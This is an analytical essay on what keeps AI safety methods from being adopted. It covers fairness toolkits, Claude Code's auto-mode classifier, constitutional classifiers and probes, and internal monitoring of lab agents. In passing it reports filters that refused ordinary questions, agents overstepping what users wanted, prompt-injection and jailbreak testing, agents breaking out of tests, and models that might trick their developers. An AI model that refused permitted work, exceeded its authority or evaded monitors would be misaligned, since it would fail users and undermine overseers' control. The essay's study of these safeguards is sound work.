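Shi and colleagues tested AI advice rather than tools for looking inside a language model. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) expect public collections of sparse autoencoders, such as GemmaScope, to help safety research in the long term, but they call the features only "seemingly interpretable". A persuasive label on a feature could mislead an engineer as SHAP's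 bars did, but the specialists who use these tools may be more careful than the people in the earlier studies. Researchers could find out by adapting the altered-chart test, mislabeling some features and checking who notices.

### Fairness toolkits at work

Fairness toolkits have had more varied problems, and better charts would solve only some of them. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on 25 product teams and surveyed 267 more. Lee and Singh later compared six open-source toolkits and, as Deng and colleagues report, found gaps between what the toolkits could do and what practitioners needed. Deng's team watched 11 practitioners try AIF360 and Fairlearn for the first time while building a model for deciding which pupils should get extra tutoring.

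Some of the trouble came from the interface. Participants found many of the technical names unintuitive and wanted more explanation of when to use each measure. Seven of the 11 tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring facts such as the pupil's sex. None of the seven considered that this can make unfairness worse, or that other facts may reveal the same information. A toolkit could display a warning when someone tries this approach.

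The toolkits also had to fit the way people already worked. Ten of the 11 said a toolkit would need to be easy to add to their existing process. Many liked Fairlearn because its commands resembled those of scikit-learn, a package they already used. When the fit was poor, some people changed the problem to suit the tool. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. If the categories are pass and fail, a pupil likely to fail by one point looks the same as one likely to fail by ten, although the second may need much more tutoring. François and colleagues write that AI safety tools in general often duplicate one another and don't work together, so developers spend more time and money combining them.

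Teams often lacked the data they needed to compare groups. Holstein and colleagues found that many teams knew who belonged to which group only at the level of a region or school, if at all. One team working on automated hiring built a program to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided not to use it. Even a complete record of groups may not be enough. In the bank example, the last two rows require knowing whether people would have repaid loans they never received. Teams working on chatbots or image search had a different problem, because their systems could reinforce a stereotype without making an error that would fit in such a table.

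People who found a problem didn't always have the authority or time to fix it. Most of the people Holstein's team interviewed said their employers didn't generally reward work on fairness. In the survey, 21% said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36% said it gave none. In a separate survey by Deng and colleagues, 22 of the 24 practitioners who answered the question said stakeholder demand was important in deciding whether to test for fairness. Several participants valued Fairlearn's dashboard because a clear chart can help an engineer persuade a manager, who still has to approve the work.

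These studies can't show which obstacle matters most. Holstein's team deliberately approached people whose products had been in the news for unfairness, so its interviewees were probably more motivated than most. The obstacles are more striking because even these people ran into them. In the survey, between half and three-quarters of those asked rated nearly every proposed tool as very useful, but this deserves less weight because they could say so without committing to use the tools.

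### Developers who build on someone else's model

Many developers now start with a model that another organization has trained, so they can be responsible for a product's safety without knowing much about how the model was made. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 such developers, surveyed 86, and compared their concerns with 874 reported AI incidents.

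Developers were generally well aware of risks such as leaked data, biased outputs and deliberate misuse, but their precautions were much less consistent. These precautions were often inadequate early on, when developers were preparing a project and choosing a model. The researchers identify a lack of concrete guidance as the main difficulty, along with poor documentation and missing evaluation standards. They recommend better documentation from model developers and a practical safety checklist.

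Like the password studies, the interviews showed that awareness of risks did not always lead to action, which suggests that telling developers about risks again would achieve little. But people willing to spend an hour discussing AI safety may be more aware of it than most. The interviewers also steered conversations away from topics such as superintelligence replacing humans, so the results concern ordinary product safety rather than the full range of risks AI labs study.

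Documentation is partly an interface problem, because a downstream developer may overlook a warning in a long document. But if the model's maker never tested for a particular harm, rewriting the document can't supply the missing result. The developer then has to run the test or choose another model, and a checklist can only remind her to do so.

### An easy way to measure the wrong thing

Deng and colleagues watched practitioners use toolkits, and most copied code directly from the examples. Only one tried to reason about whether the chosen fairness measure or sensitive attributes suited the task. Participants had limited time, but several said they would look for a quick example at work too. Programmers do the same with cryptographic libraries, where a good example can be safe to copy because experts largely agree on which settings are secure. Experts have no similar agreement on how to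 measure fairness, and the right choice depends on what the model is for.

Suppose the bank's team copies example code that compares approval rates. The result is 60% for both groups, so the team concludes that the model is fair and never sees the difference in wrongful refusals. This can happen even when the code runs correctly and the chart is clear.

Making such a toolkit easier to use would spread this mistake. To use invented figures, if the example's measure suits 60% of products and 50 teams use it, 30 get a useful check and 20 get a misleading one. If a simpler version attracts 1,000 teams, 600 get a useful check and 400 get a misleading one. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on what the 400 would otherwise have done. The main harm is false confidence if they would have checked nothing, but if they would have consulted an expert, the toolkit has replaced a better check.

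Explanations carry the same risk. Kaur and colleagues cite Rudin, who argues against using after-the-fact explanations for high-stakes models because they may misrepresent what the model does. If an explanation is wrong, a clearer chart would lead more people to believe something false about the model. Toolmakers should therefore check that an explanation is accurate before improving its presentation.

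Toolkit makers face a difficult compromise because practitioners won't use a tool that requires a course in statistics. One option is to keep installation simple but require users to select which mistake would do the most harm before the toolkit calculates anything. If a bank's team selected "refusing someone who would have repaid", the toolkit would compare wrongful refusals between groups, or report that the data needed is missing.

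## Safeguards on deployed AI models and agents

Safeguards run while people are using a model, whereas fairness toolkits check it before anyone relies on it. Every safeguard check therefore uses computing power or somebody's time, and every false positive interferes with harmless work. AI companies have published figures on these effects for two kinds of safeguard: checks on what a coding agent may do to someone's computer, and filters that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

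### Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code is Anthropic's AI coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It originally asked for approval before nearly every such action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that the figure had reached 97% by August. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks.

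Anthropic takes this contrast as a sign that people approve commands by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't show that. Nearly all the commands are harmless, so someone who read each one carefully would also approve nearly all of them. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disagreeing about how to build something.

What users did to avoid the prompts is better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed, in a mode that Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines.

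Users could also avoid prompts more safely by running the agent in a sandbox, where it could do little damage. Bypassing the checks took no upkeep, but users had to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and anything that needed network access broke the isolation.

### A classifier takes over the reviewing

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, gives most of the reviewing to a classifier, which here means a second AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action. Anthropic describes three tiers in the engineering report:

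1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. So do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the programmer can review and undo them later.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including most commands and anything sent over the internet.

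The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information more carefully. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so the agent can't keep trying indefinitely and the classifier's mistakes can't halt the work permanently.

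From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set a different default. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for the computing the classifier uses, which removed one reason to turn it off. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scripted runs and the configuration for US health-privacy rules still start with manual approval.

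In its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic recommended using the new mode in isolated environments. By August it was making auto mode the default for ordinary work, though it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Much of the case for the new default rests on an experiment. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

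Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, but about 5% of those they saw after answering 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

Humans stopped only six commands that auto mode's classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. In this setting, having a person approve every command after the classifier would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point.

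The experiment probably underestimates how careful programmers are with their own work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have felt as safe as the volunteers in laboratory studies of browser warnings. But even if programmers working on their own projects stopped dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would stop only 54% of them.

A more serious problem is that the planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a classifier could identify them from the text, whereas many real cases depend on what the user wanted. If a programmer asks Claude to "clean up old branches", he knows whether he means the copies on his own machine or the ones his colleagues share, but the classifier has to infer it. In the engineering report, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it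 missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

Each tester met only one planted command, so the experiment can't show how any one person's attention changed. The fall from 17% to 5% is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Habituation is still a likely explanation, because people habituate to other repeated warnings. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, the 89% is much less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests.

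### Catches and false blocks

The August experiment didn't measure how often either reviewer blocks harmless actions. The best source for that is the engineering report, in which the classifier reviewed 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees and wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 actions of which 10 are dangerous, an invented proportion.

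| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped, out of 10 | Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, August | 1.4 | Not measured |
| First stage alone, March | 9.3 | 849 |
| Both stages, March | 8.3 | 40 |
| Auto mode, August | 8.9 | Not measured |

The second stage lets one more dangerous action through and avoids about 800 false blocks. Without it, auto mode would interrupt the agent so often that many users would probably go back to bypassing every check. With both stages, the classifier blocks about five harmless actions for each dangerous one. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the ratio would be about 48 to one. Certificate warnings have the same base-rate problem, but false blocks disrupt users less here because the agent usually finds another way without involving them.

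The March miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The false-block rate comes from Anthropic's own staff, and the classifier might make more mistakes on other companies' projects.

The false-block rate also helps in judging claims that auto mode is working. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of customers' experiences, includes an analysis by the software company Gusto that found a block in roughly 10% of sessions. Vorwerck calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, has a 10% chance of at least one block.

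### Who checked the result?

Anthropic ran or commissioned nearly all of this research, and it gains commercially when its agent works without stopping. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions. Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on business plans submit about 25% more code changes, though people who chose the mode may already have been more productive.

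The company's evidence from real sessions has a similar weakness. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, an AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some switched to manual approval for their riskiest work. A Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure so that he can verify each action. Manual sessions may therefore have had more serious harm because more was at stake.

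Outside firms tested parts of the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which text planted in a web page or file tries to redirect the agent. All 720 attempts failed against each of three Claude models in auto mode. With all permission checks bypassed, an average of only 0.09% succeeded, or about two attempts across the three models. Because the models themselves resisted almost every attack, the test provides very little evidence about how well auto mode works.

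Neither firm repeated the comparison with human reviewers, and nobody else appears to have published a replication. Early outside comment was favourable but included no new measurements. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that auto mode was not entirely safe but was much safer than skipping permissions, and that many people had been approving requests without much thought.

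A randomized trial with real users would be more convincing. When Anthropic changed the default, it could have randomly assigned some new sessions to each mode and counted serious harms in both groups. Until someone does this, the evidence supports auto mode for people who would otherwise click through prompts or bypass them. If a quarter of sessions bypass the prompts and people stop 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, prompts stop about 10% of dangerous commands overall. Anthropic called the March version of auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command.

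### Filters that refused too much

AI companies also screen conversations for requests that could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Models learn to refuse such requests in training, but people find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get around a model's safeguards. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) therefore added two classifiers to Anthropic's models. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. They trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

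The first version of the classifiers resisted attack well, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. The team then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the blocking thresholds, and built the classifiers from a smaller model. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

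The drop from 44% to 0.38% exaggerates the improvement, because the second version screened for a narrower list. Applied to the original, broader list, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is still a 96% reduction. The improved classifiers also let through fewer of the attacks collected against the strict version, though the attackers hadn't had a chance to adapt to the improved classifiers.

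### How a probe cuts the cost

The next step was to avoid running a compute-heavy classifier on every conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a single classifier that reads each answer together with the question. It was harder to fool than the earlier pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier, which needs about a third as much compute, to screen every exchange and pass on only the roughly 10% it flagged to the larger one.

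If a small classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange and a large one uses three, checking 100 exchanges with the large one uses 300 units. If the small classifier checks all 100 first and passes 10 to the large one, the total is 130. The small classifier can also be set to flag exchanges more readily, since a false alarm at that stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

By then the first stage accounted for 77% of the computation, so the team replaced it with a probe. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers that represent the text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham's team, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations for each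 piece of text, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier pair | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
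| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The fall in cost is dramatic. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company puts the added computing at roughly 1%, down from 23.7%.

Within the 2026 study, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and adding the probe raised them slightly. Anthropic's summary reports a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different studies and different samples of traffic. The improvement in security is also uncertain, because testers would have found at most one weakness about 12% of the time even if the final system had been no stronger than the earlier pair.

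Google DeepMind reached a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports probes that cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor. The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending only the doubtful ones to Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

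The team's error measure shows how much false alarms matter to a company. It counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are much rarer than ordinary use. The team also looked for designs that avoided a form of training that cost 22 times as much for similar accuracy. Google has since used the findings to put probes into its Gemini products.

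Cunningham's team write that costs and refusals had made the earlier classifiers less practical to deploy. That is good evidence that friction mattered, but friction alone wasn't decisive. Kramár and colleagues note that leading AI companies were already using safeguards against misuse before either team published its cheaper design.

### A better filter can still be too strict

Companies also choose how cautious their filters are, however efficient the classifier is. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with unusually strict filters because the underlying model was very capable at hacking. When a filter flagged a request, a weaker model answered it. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, and describes an immunologist who triggered the filters with standard cancer terminology. In Understanding AI's *Anthropic's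 Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, a reporter triggered them by asking "What is protein?"

Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, consulted experts and updated the training data. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the new version blocked 85% fewer harmless queries than the original. Switching to a weaker model was also less harmful than refusing would have been, since a student asking about protein still got an answer.

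Users objected more strongly to a safeguard they couldn't see. Anthropic had planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers to users who seemed to be developing a competing advanced model, without telling them. Researchers pointed out that they could no longer tell whether a poor answer came from the model or the safeguard. Within days, Anthropic agreed to switch those requests openly to a weaker model. Whitten and Tygar had found a similar lack of feedback in PGP.

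### Shared software for testing models

Testing safeguards and models requires software to send questions to a model, run any tools it uses, and grade the results. If each organization writes this software itself, they repeat each other's work and may get different results from the same test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, provides the common parts in a free program called Inspect. A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model should attempt them, and a "scorer" that grades the answers. Users can then run the same test on models from different companies.

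A shared framework saves more work as the number of tests and models grows. Linking eight tests to five models separately takes 40 connections, while linking each test and model to the framework takes 13. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, replaced its own working software with Inspect, a shared framework, so it evidently thought switching was worth the trouble.

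Even with a common format, testers still have to decide what to connect to the model, so the format doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Trajectory Labs gave two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the same browser connection, which it had built itself. This made the models easier to compare, but it left out the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their own browser extensions, so a customer choosing between the finished products would need a different test.

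## Work out what keeps an AI safety method from being adopted

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have put classifiers and probes that take little compute into their products. There is much less public evidence of safeguards on the AI that companies use internally. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for them. Its *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) lists no control plan or implemented safeguards at Anthropic or DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Google DeepMind had an early sketch of a plan, without technical details.

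Someone who wants companies to monitor their own AI could make the monitoring software easier to install, but that helps only if installation is the obstacle. There are at least five candidates:

| Possible obstacle | Sign | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method doesn't work well enough | It succeeds only in its inventors' own experiments | Try it on the laboratory's real cases, with people trying to defeat it | More research |
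| It costs too much compute, delay or usefulness | Teams get it working, then turn it off | Measure the cost, then offer a cheaper version and see if teams keep it on | Cut the cost, or use it only where the risk is high |
| It doesn't fit the training or deployment software | People who want it give up during setup | Install it for one team and check three months later | Ready-made connections, documentation, safe defaults |
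| The laboratory has too little reason to use it | It works and is cheap, but installing it is nobody's job | See whether uptake jumps after an incident, a law or a large customer's demand | Regulation, contracts, outside audits |
| The method is unknown or private | Engineers haven't heard of it, or use it without saying so | Ask them, in confidence if necessary | Publish it, or share it between companies |

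Installing the method for a team is the most direct test of ergonomics, because it removes the integration work but none of the other obstacles. The three-month wait matters because a team may accept free help and then drop the method at the next software update.

A failed installation test doesn't rule out ergonomics, though, because a second obstacle may also be preventing adoption. In an invented example, a company has 40 teams building AI agents. It installs a monitor for ten of them, requires another ten to report on monitoring before each release, does both for ten more, and leaves the last ten alone. Three months later, the monitor is running in two of the teams with only the installation, three with only the requirement, eight with both, and one with neither. If the company had tried installation alone, it would have concluded that ergonomics hardly mattered. There are too few leading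 laboratories to run this experiment across companies, but one large laboratory could run it across its own teams.

### Does the method work?

A laboratory that declines an unproven method may be right to do so. Companies and outside evaluators told NPR that the science of evaluating AI is far from ensuring that systems always behave as people intend. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, said it is very hard to make test results informative about settings that weren't tested.

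A method can also stop working as models improve. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports a researcher's warning that models could trick their developers once the models are smarter, and that many existing safety schemes would then "go out the window". A method's success in tests on today's model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a much more capable one.

Making a method easy to use before anyone has shown that it works can do harm. Suppose a slow manual review covers 20% of a company's AI systems and catches half of the serious problems in those systems. If problems are spread evenly, that is 10% of the total. The company then replaces the review with a convenient tool that covers every system but catches only 2% of serious problems, so it catches far fewer problems than before despite covering five times as many systems. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and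 colleagues, 2026) criticizes AI companies' "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning auditing and documentation practices that nobody has connected to safer outcomes. Phishing training had similarly become a large industry by the time long randomized trials showed how little it did.

A method needs some engineering before other people can test it, but a rough version that two outside teams can run is enough. Dashboards and ready-made integrations can wait until the method has caught problems in cases its inventors didn't choose.

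### What the developer gives up

Researchers at Redwood Research often think of safety as something a developer buys with usefulness. The developer will give up only so much usefulness, so it picks the methods that prevent the most harm within that budget. Suppose it will accept a 5% loss and can choose from three methods that stop different incidents:

| Method | Loss of usefulness | Serious incidents prevented, out of 100 |
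|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1% | 10 |
| Filter | 4% | 20 |
| Second model that reviews all work | 6% | 25 |

The developer chooses the monitor and the filter, which together prevent 30 incidents. If engineers cut the loss caused by the reviewing model from 6% to 1%, the developer can use it with the filter instead and prevent 45. Using all three would then prevent even more, but the developer would have to accept a 6% loss. Safety researchers can therefore help either by reducing the loss a method causes or by persuading the developer to accept a larger one.

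This is the best argument for treating cost as the main obstacle. Anthropic's weapons filters support it, since the first version refused too many requests to be suitable for a commercial product. Poor ergonomics also counts as a cost in the model, because it takes up engineers' time that could go to other work.

The model works well for a developer that takes the risk seriously but is in a hurry. It also works if safety-minded employees can bargain with the company, for example by threatening to leave, because they will ask for the measures that do the most good within what the company will concede.

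Making a safety method easier to adopt helps much less if the company acts only under pressure from regulators or the public, who may have different ideas about what is safe. The company then has a reason to adopt whatever satisfies them. It might add a conspicuous filter that prevents little and ignore a monitor that costs almost nothing, because nobody outside has asked for one. Making the monitor even cheaper wouldn't change that. Researchers should here prefer methods that outsiders can check and that still work when the company puts little effort into them.

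### Engineers with five days

Deadlines are the best argument for ergonomics. In Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that outside evaluators used to have about five weeks to test a model before launch and now have as little as five days. Suppose a test takes four days to connect to the model. That leaves 31 days for testing under the five-week deadline, but only one under the five-day deadline. Cutting the setup to one day adds about 10% to the testing time in the first case and quadruples it in the second. Shorter deadlines therefore give engineers more reason to skip methods that are hard to connect, even ones they believe in.

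Canal's company sells evaluations, so he has an interest in longer testing periods, and five days is an extreme case. But the same reasoning applies to anyone with a release date.

Agents can add to the integration work. Microsoft's *Agent control specification runtime governance* describes companies whose rules for AI agents are scattered across prompts, application code and framework-specific connections. Their security teams have no standard way to set one policy for all the agents, so each new safeguard may need separate work for every agent. Microsoft is promoting its own specification as the remedy, and its description covers companies that build products with agents, not the laboratories that train the models.

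But the company chose the deadline, and could give evaluators five weeks again. If it won't, the hurry comes from the company's incentives, though easier tools are still worth having.

### Are laboratories like PGP users?

The volunteers who struggled with PGP were beginners with little time and no power to change the program, whereas a leading AI laboratory has experts, time and the ability to rewrite a tool it dislikes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier laboratory now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. Laboratories also employ many of the people who invent the methods. Anthropic's researchers developed its classifiers, and Google DeepMind's developed the probes in Gemini. A laboratory may need to install a method only once to protect every user of a model. Even if that took three engineers six months, the expense would be tiny for a company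 that spends billions on computing.

This is a good reason not to expect laboratories to fail as PGP's users did. It is a weaker reason to reject a comparison with website operators. Hosting companies had the expertise to set up HTTPS, but they turned it on for millions of customers only after certificates became free and automatic. Busy experts may put off a difficult installation even when they know how to do it. The engineer who has to keep a monitor working during a training run may also not be the researcher who invented it.

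The adopters of safety methods also include businesses that run models trained by other companies. The French company Mistral releases models that others can download and run. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can build in the safety controls they need. Many of those businesses presumably have no safety researchers. The comparison with earlier usability studies fits them much better than it fits the frontier laboratories, so making safety methods easier to use probably does more good at these businesses.

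### When nobody requires it

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document at the White House. They pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to NPR, the steps are voluntary, and the document signalled that the government would not regulate for now. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can choose not to adopt a safety method even if it works, costs little and is quick to install.

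Competition gives an AI company a reason to weaken its safety commitments. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required a slowdown if a model crossed certain danger thresholds before the company had adequate protections. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, as saying that it created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had just weakened its promise, so it had an interest in blaming rivals, but neither man blamed a shortage of usable tools.

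Kroll's team find the same pattern in older disasters. People often knew about the hazard beforehand and didn't act, because their organizations saw safety work as a source of cost and delay. Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8. It argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well on a military tanker, despite important differences that nobody told pilots about. These cases are evidence that incentives can defeat safety work, but they can't show how often that happens, because a study of disasters leaves out the known hazards that companies dealt with properly.

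The timing of adoption is more informative. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* describes how, over about three months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI went from saying that their models lacked dangerous biological capabilities to saying that their most powerful models might have them, and that classifiers blocked the harmful outputs. A company that says this needs the classifier to justify releasing the model. No release depends in the same way on monitoring the agents that a company's own staff use.

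Incidents have a similar effect. In 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and reached real systems. Verma (2026) observes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories then moved quickly to tighten security. The tools probably didn't become much easier to install in those few weeks, so ease of use can't explain the change. The companies had learned more about the risk and had a stronger motive to act. But Verma also argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI can do. The incidents got companies to use the measures they already had, but better detection methods still had to be developed.

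Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned. Robinson gives mixed support to the idea that rules would be enough. He thinks companies aren't nearly careful enough, but he wants people to look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. People who resign in protest are probably more worried than colleagues who stay, but Robinson had an unusually good view of how OpenAI handled its own findings.

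Governments have begun to apply outside pressure. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California has passed one law setting standards for independent verification organizations and another creating a registry of AI evaluators. An expert panel will advise on whether evaluators should work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Evaluators currently sign contracts with the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to avoid upsetting a client. A badly written rule could also lead companies to install a monitor that satisfies the auditor but whose output nobody reads. A rule requiring companies to report what share of planted test cases their monitor caught would be harder to satisfy in name only.

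### Methods that stay inside the company

A company may also use a method privately, which can lead outsiders to think nobody uses it. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts from current and former employees. Its author is confident that leading laboratories keep some safety work private, but much less confident about why.

Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI didn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said it published most of its research relevant to extreme risks. Both could be right, since French-Owen was mainly describing work on practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. But Steven Adler, a former employee, met resistance when he wanted to publish research that drew attention to extreme risks. The Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

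Most of the secrecy may have ordinary causes. Writing a good paper takes time, small engineering improvements may not seem worth one, and details of a safeguard can help attackers get around it. A company might also keep an effective method quiet because it would rather not pay to use it and doesn't want to be criticized for that. This is speculation, but if it happens, the obstacle to adoption is cost, and publishing the method would reveal that.

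Companies could share methods without publishing everything. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The public description of the agreement doesn't appear to cover techniques for dealing with them. Short research notes would also help, because they take much less work to write than papers.

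### One method, five tests

One example of a safety method is a monitor that reviews what a laboratory's own agents do on its internal systems. Five months after the July 2025 search, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) concluded that leading companies' talk of extreme risk had not yet led to credible internal monitoring. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of deploying models internally.

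**Is it unknown or private?** This question should come first because it takes the least effort to answer. The institute's entries are marked "none found", which doesn't mean that none existed. An outsider should ask the company under a confidentiality agreement before trying to explain an absence. The general idea isn't secret, since Anthropic has described in detail the classifier that reviews its coding agent's actions.

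**Does it work?** That classifier caught most of the planted commands and most of the real overreach in Anthropic's tests, so it is useful against careless agents. Neither test covered a capable model deliberately hiding its actions, so the laboratory should have a team try to build such a model that gets past the monitor.

**Does it take too much computing or staff time?** Computing probably isn't the obstacle, because probes now need little of it, but staff time could be. Suppose a monitor reviews a million harmless actions a day by internal agents. At the classifier's false-block rate of 0.4%, it would raise 4,000 false alarms. Reviewing each for two minutes would take 133 hours a day, or about 17 full-time staff. If agents resolved 95% of the alarms by trying a safer approach, as Claude usually does, people could review the rest in less than seven hours a day.

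**Does it fit the software?** The laboratory can count the routes its agents use to run commands. If all commands pass through one system, connecting the monitor to that system covers every agent. If every research group has written its own scripts, the monitor will miss many agents until someone connects it to those scripts. Published evidence doesn't settle this question, and watching engineers try to install the monitor would teach the most here.

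**Is there enough reason to use it?** Customers never see internal agents, so they have little reason to ask about them. The rapid lockdown after the incidents of 2026 suggests that a lack of motive had been a large part of the problem.

On this evidence, weak incentives are the most likely reason for the delay, and poor integration is the next most likely. The laboratory could test both by requiring one research group to monitor its agents and sending an engineer to install the monitoring software. If the group is still running it after three months, the next step is to integrate it with the other groups' systems. If people have switched it off, the laboratory should be able to tell from the alarm log whether it interrupted them too often.
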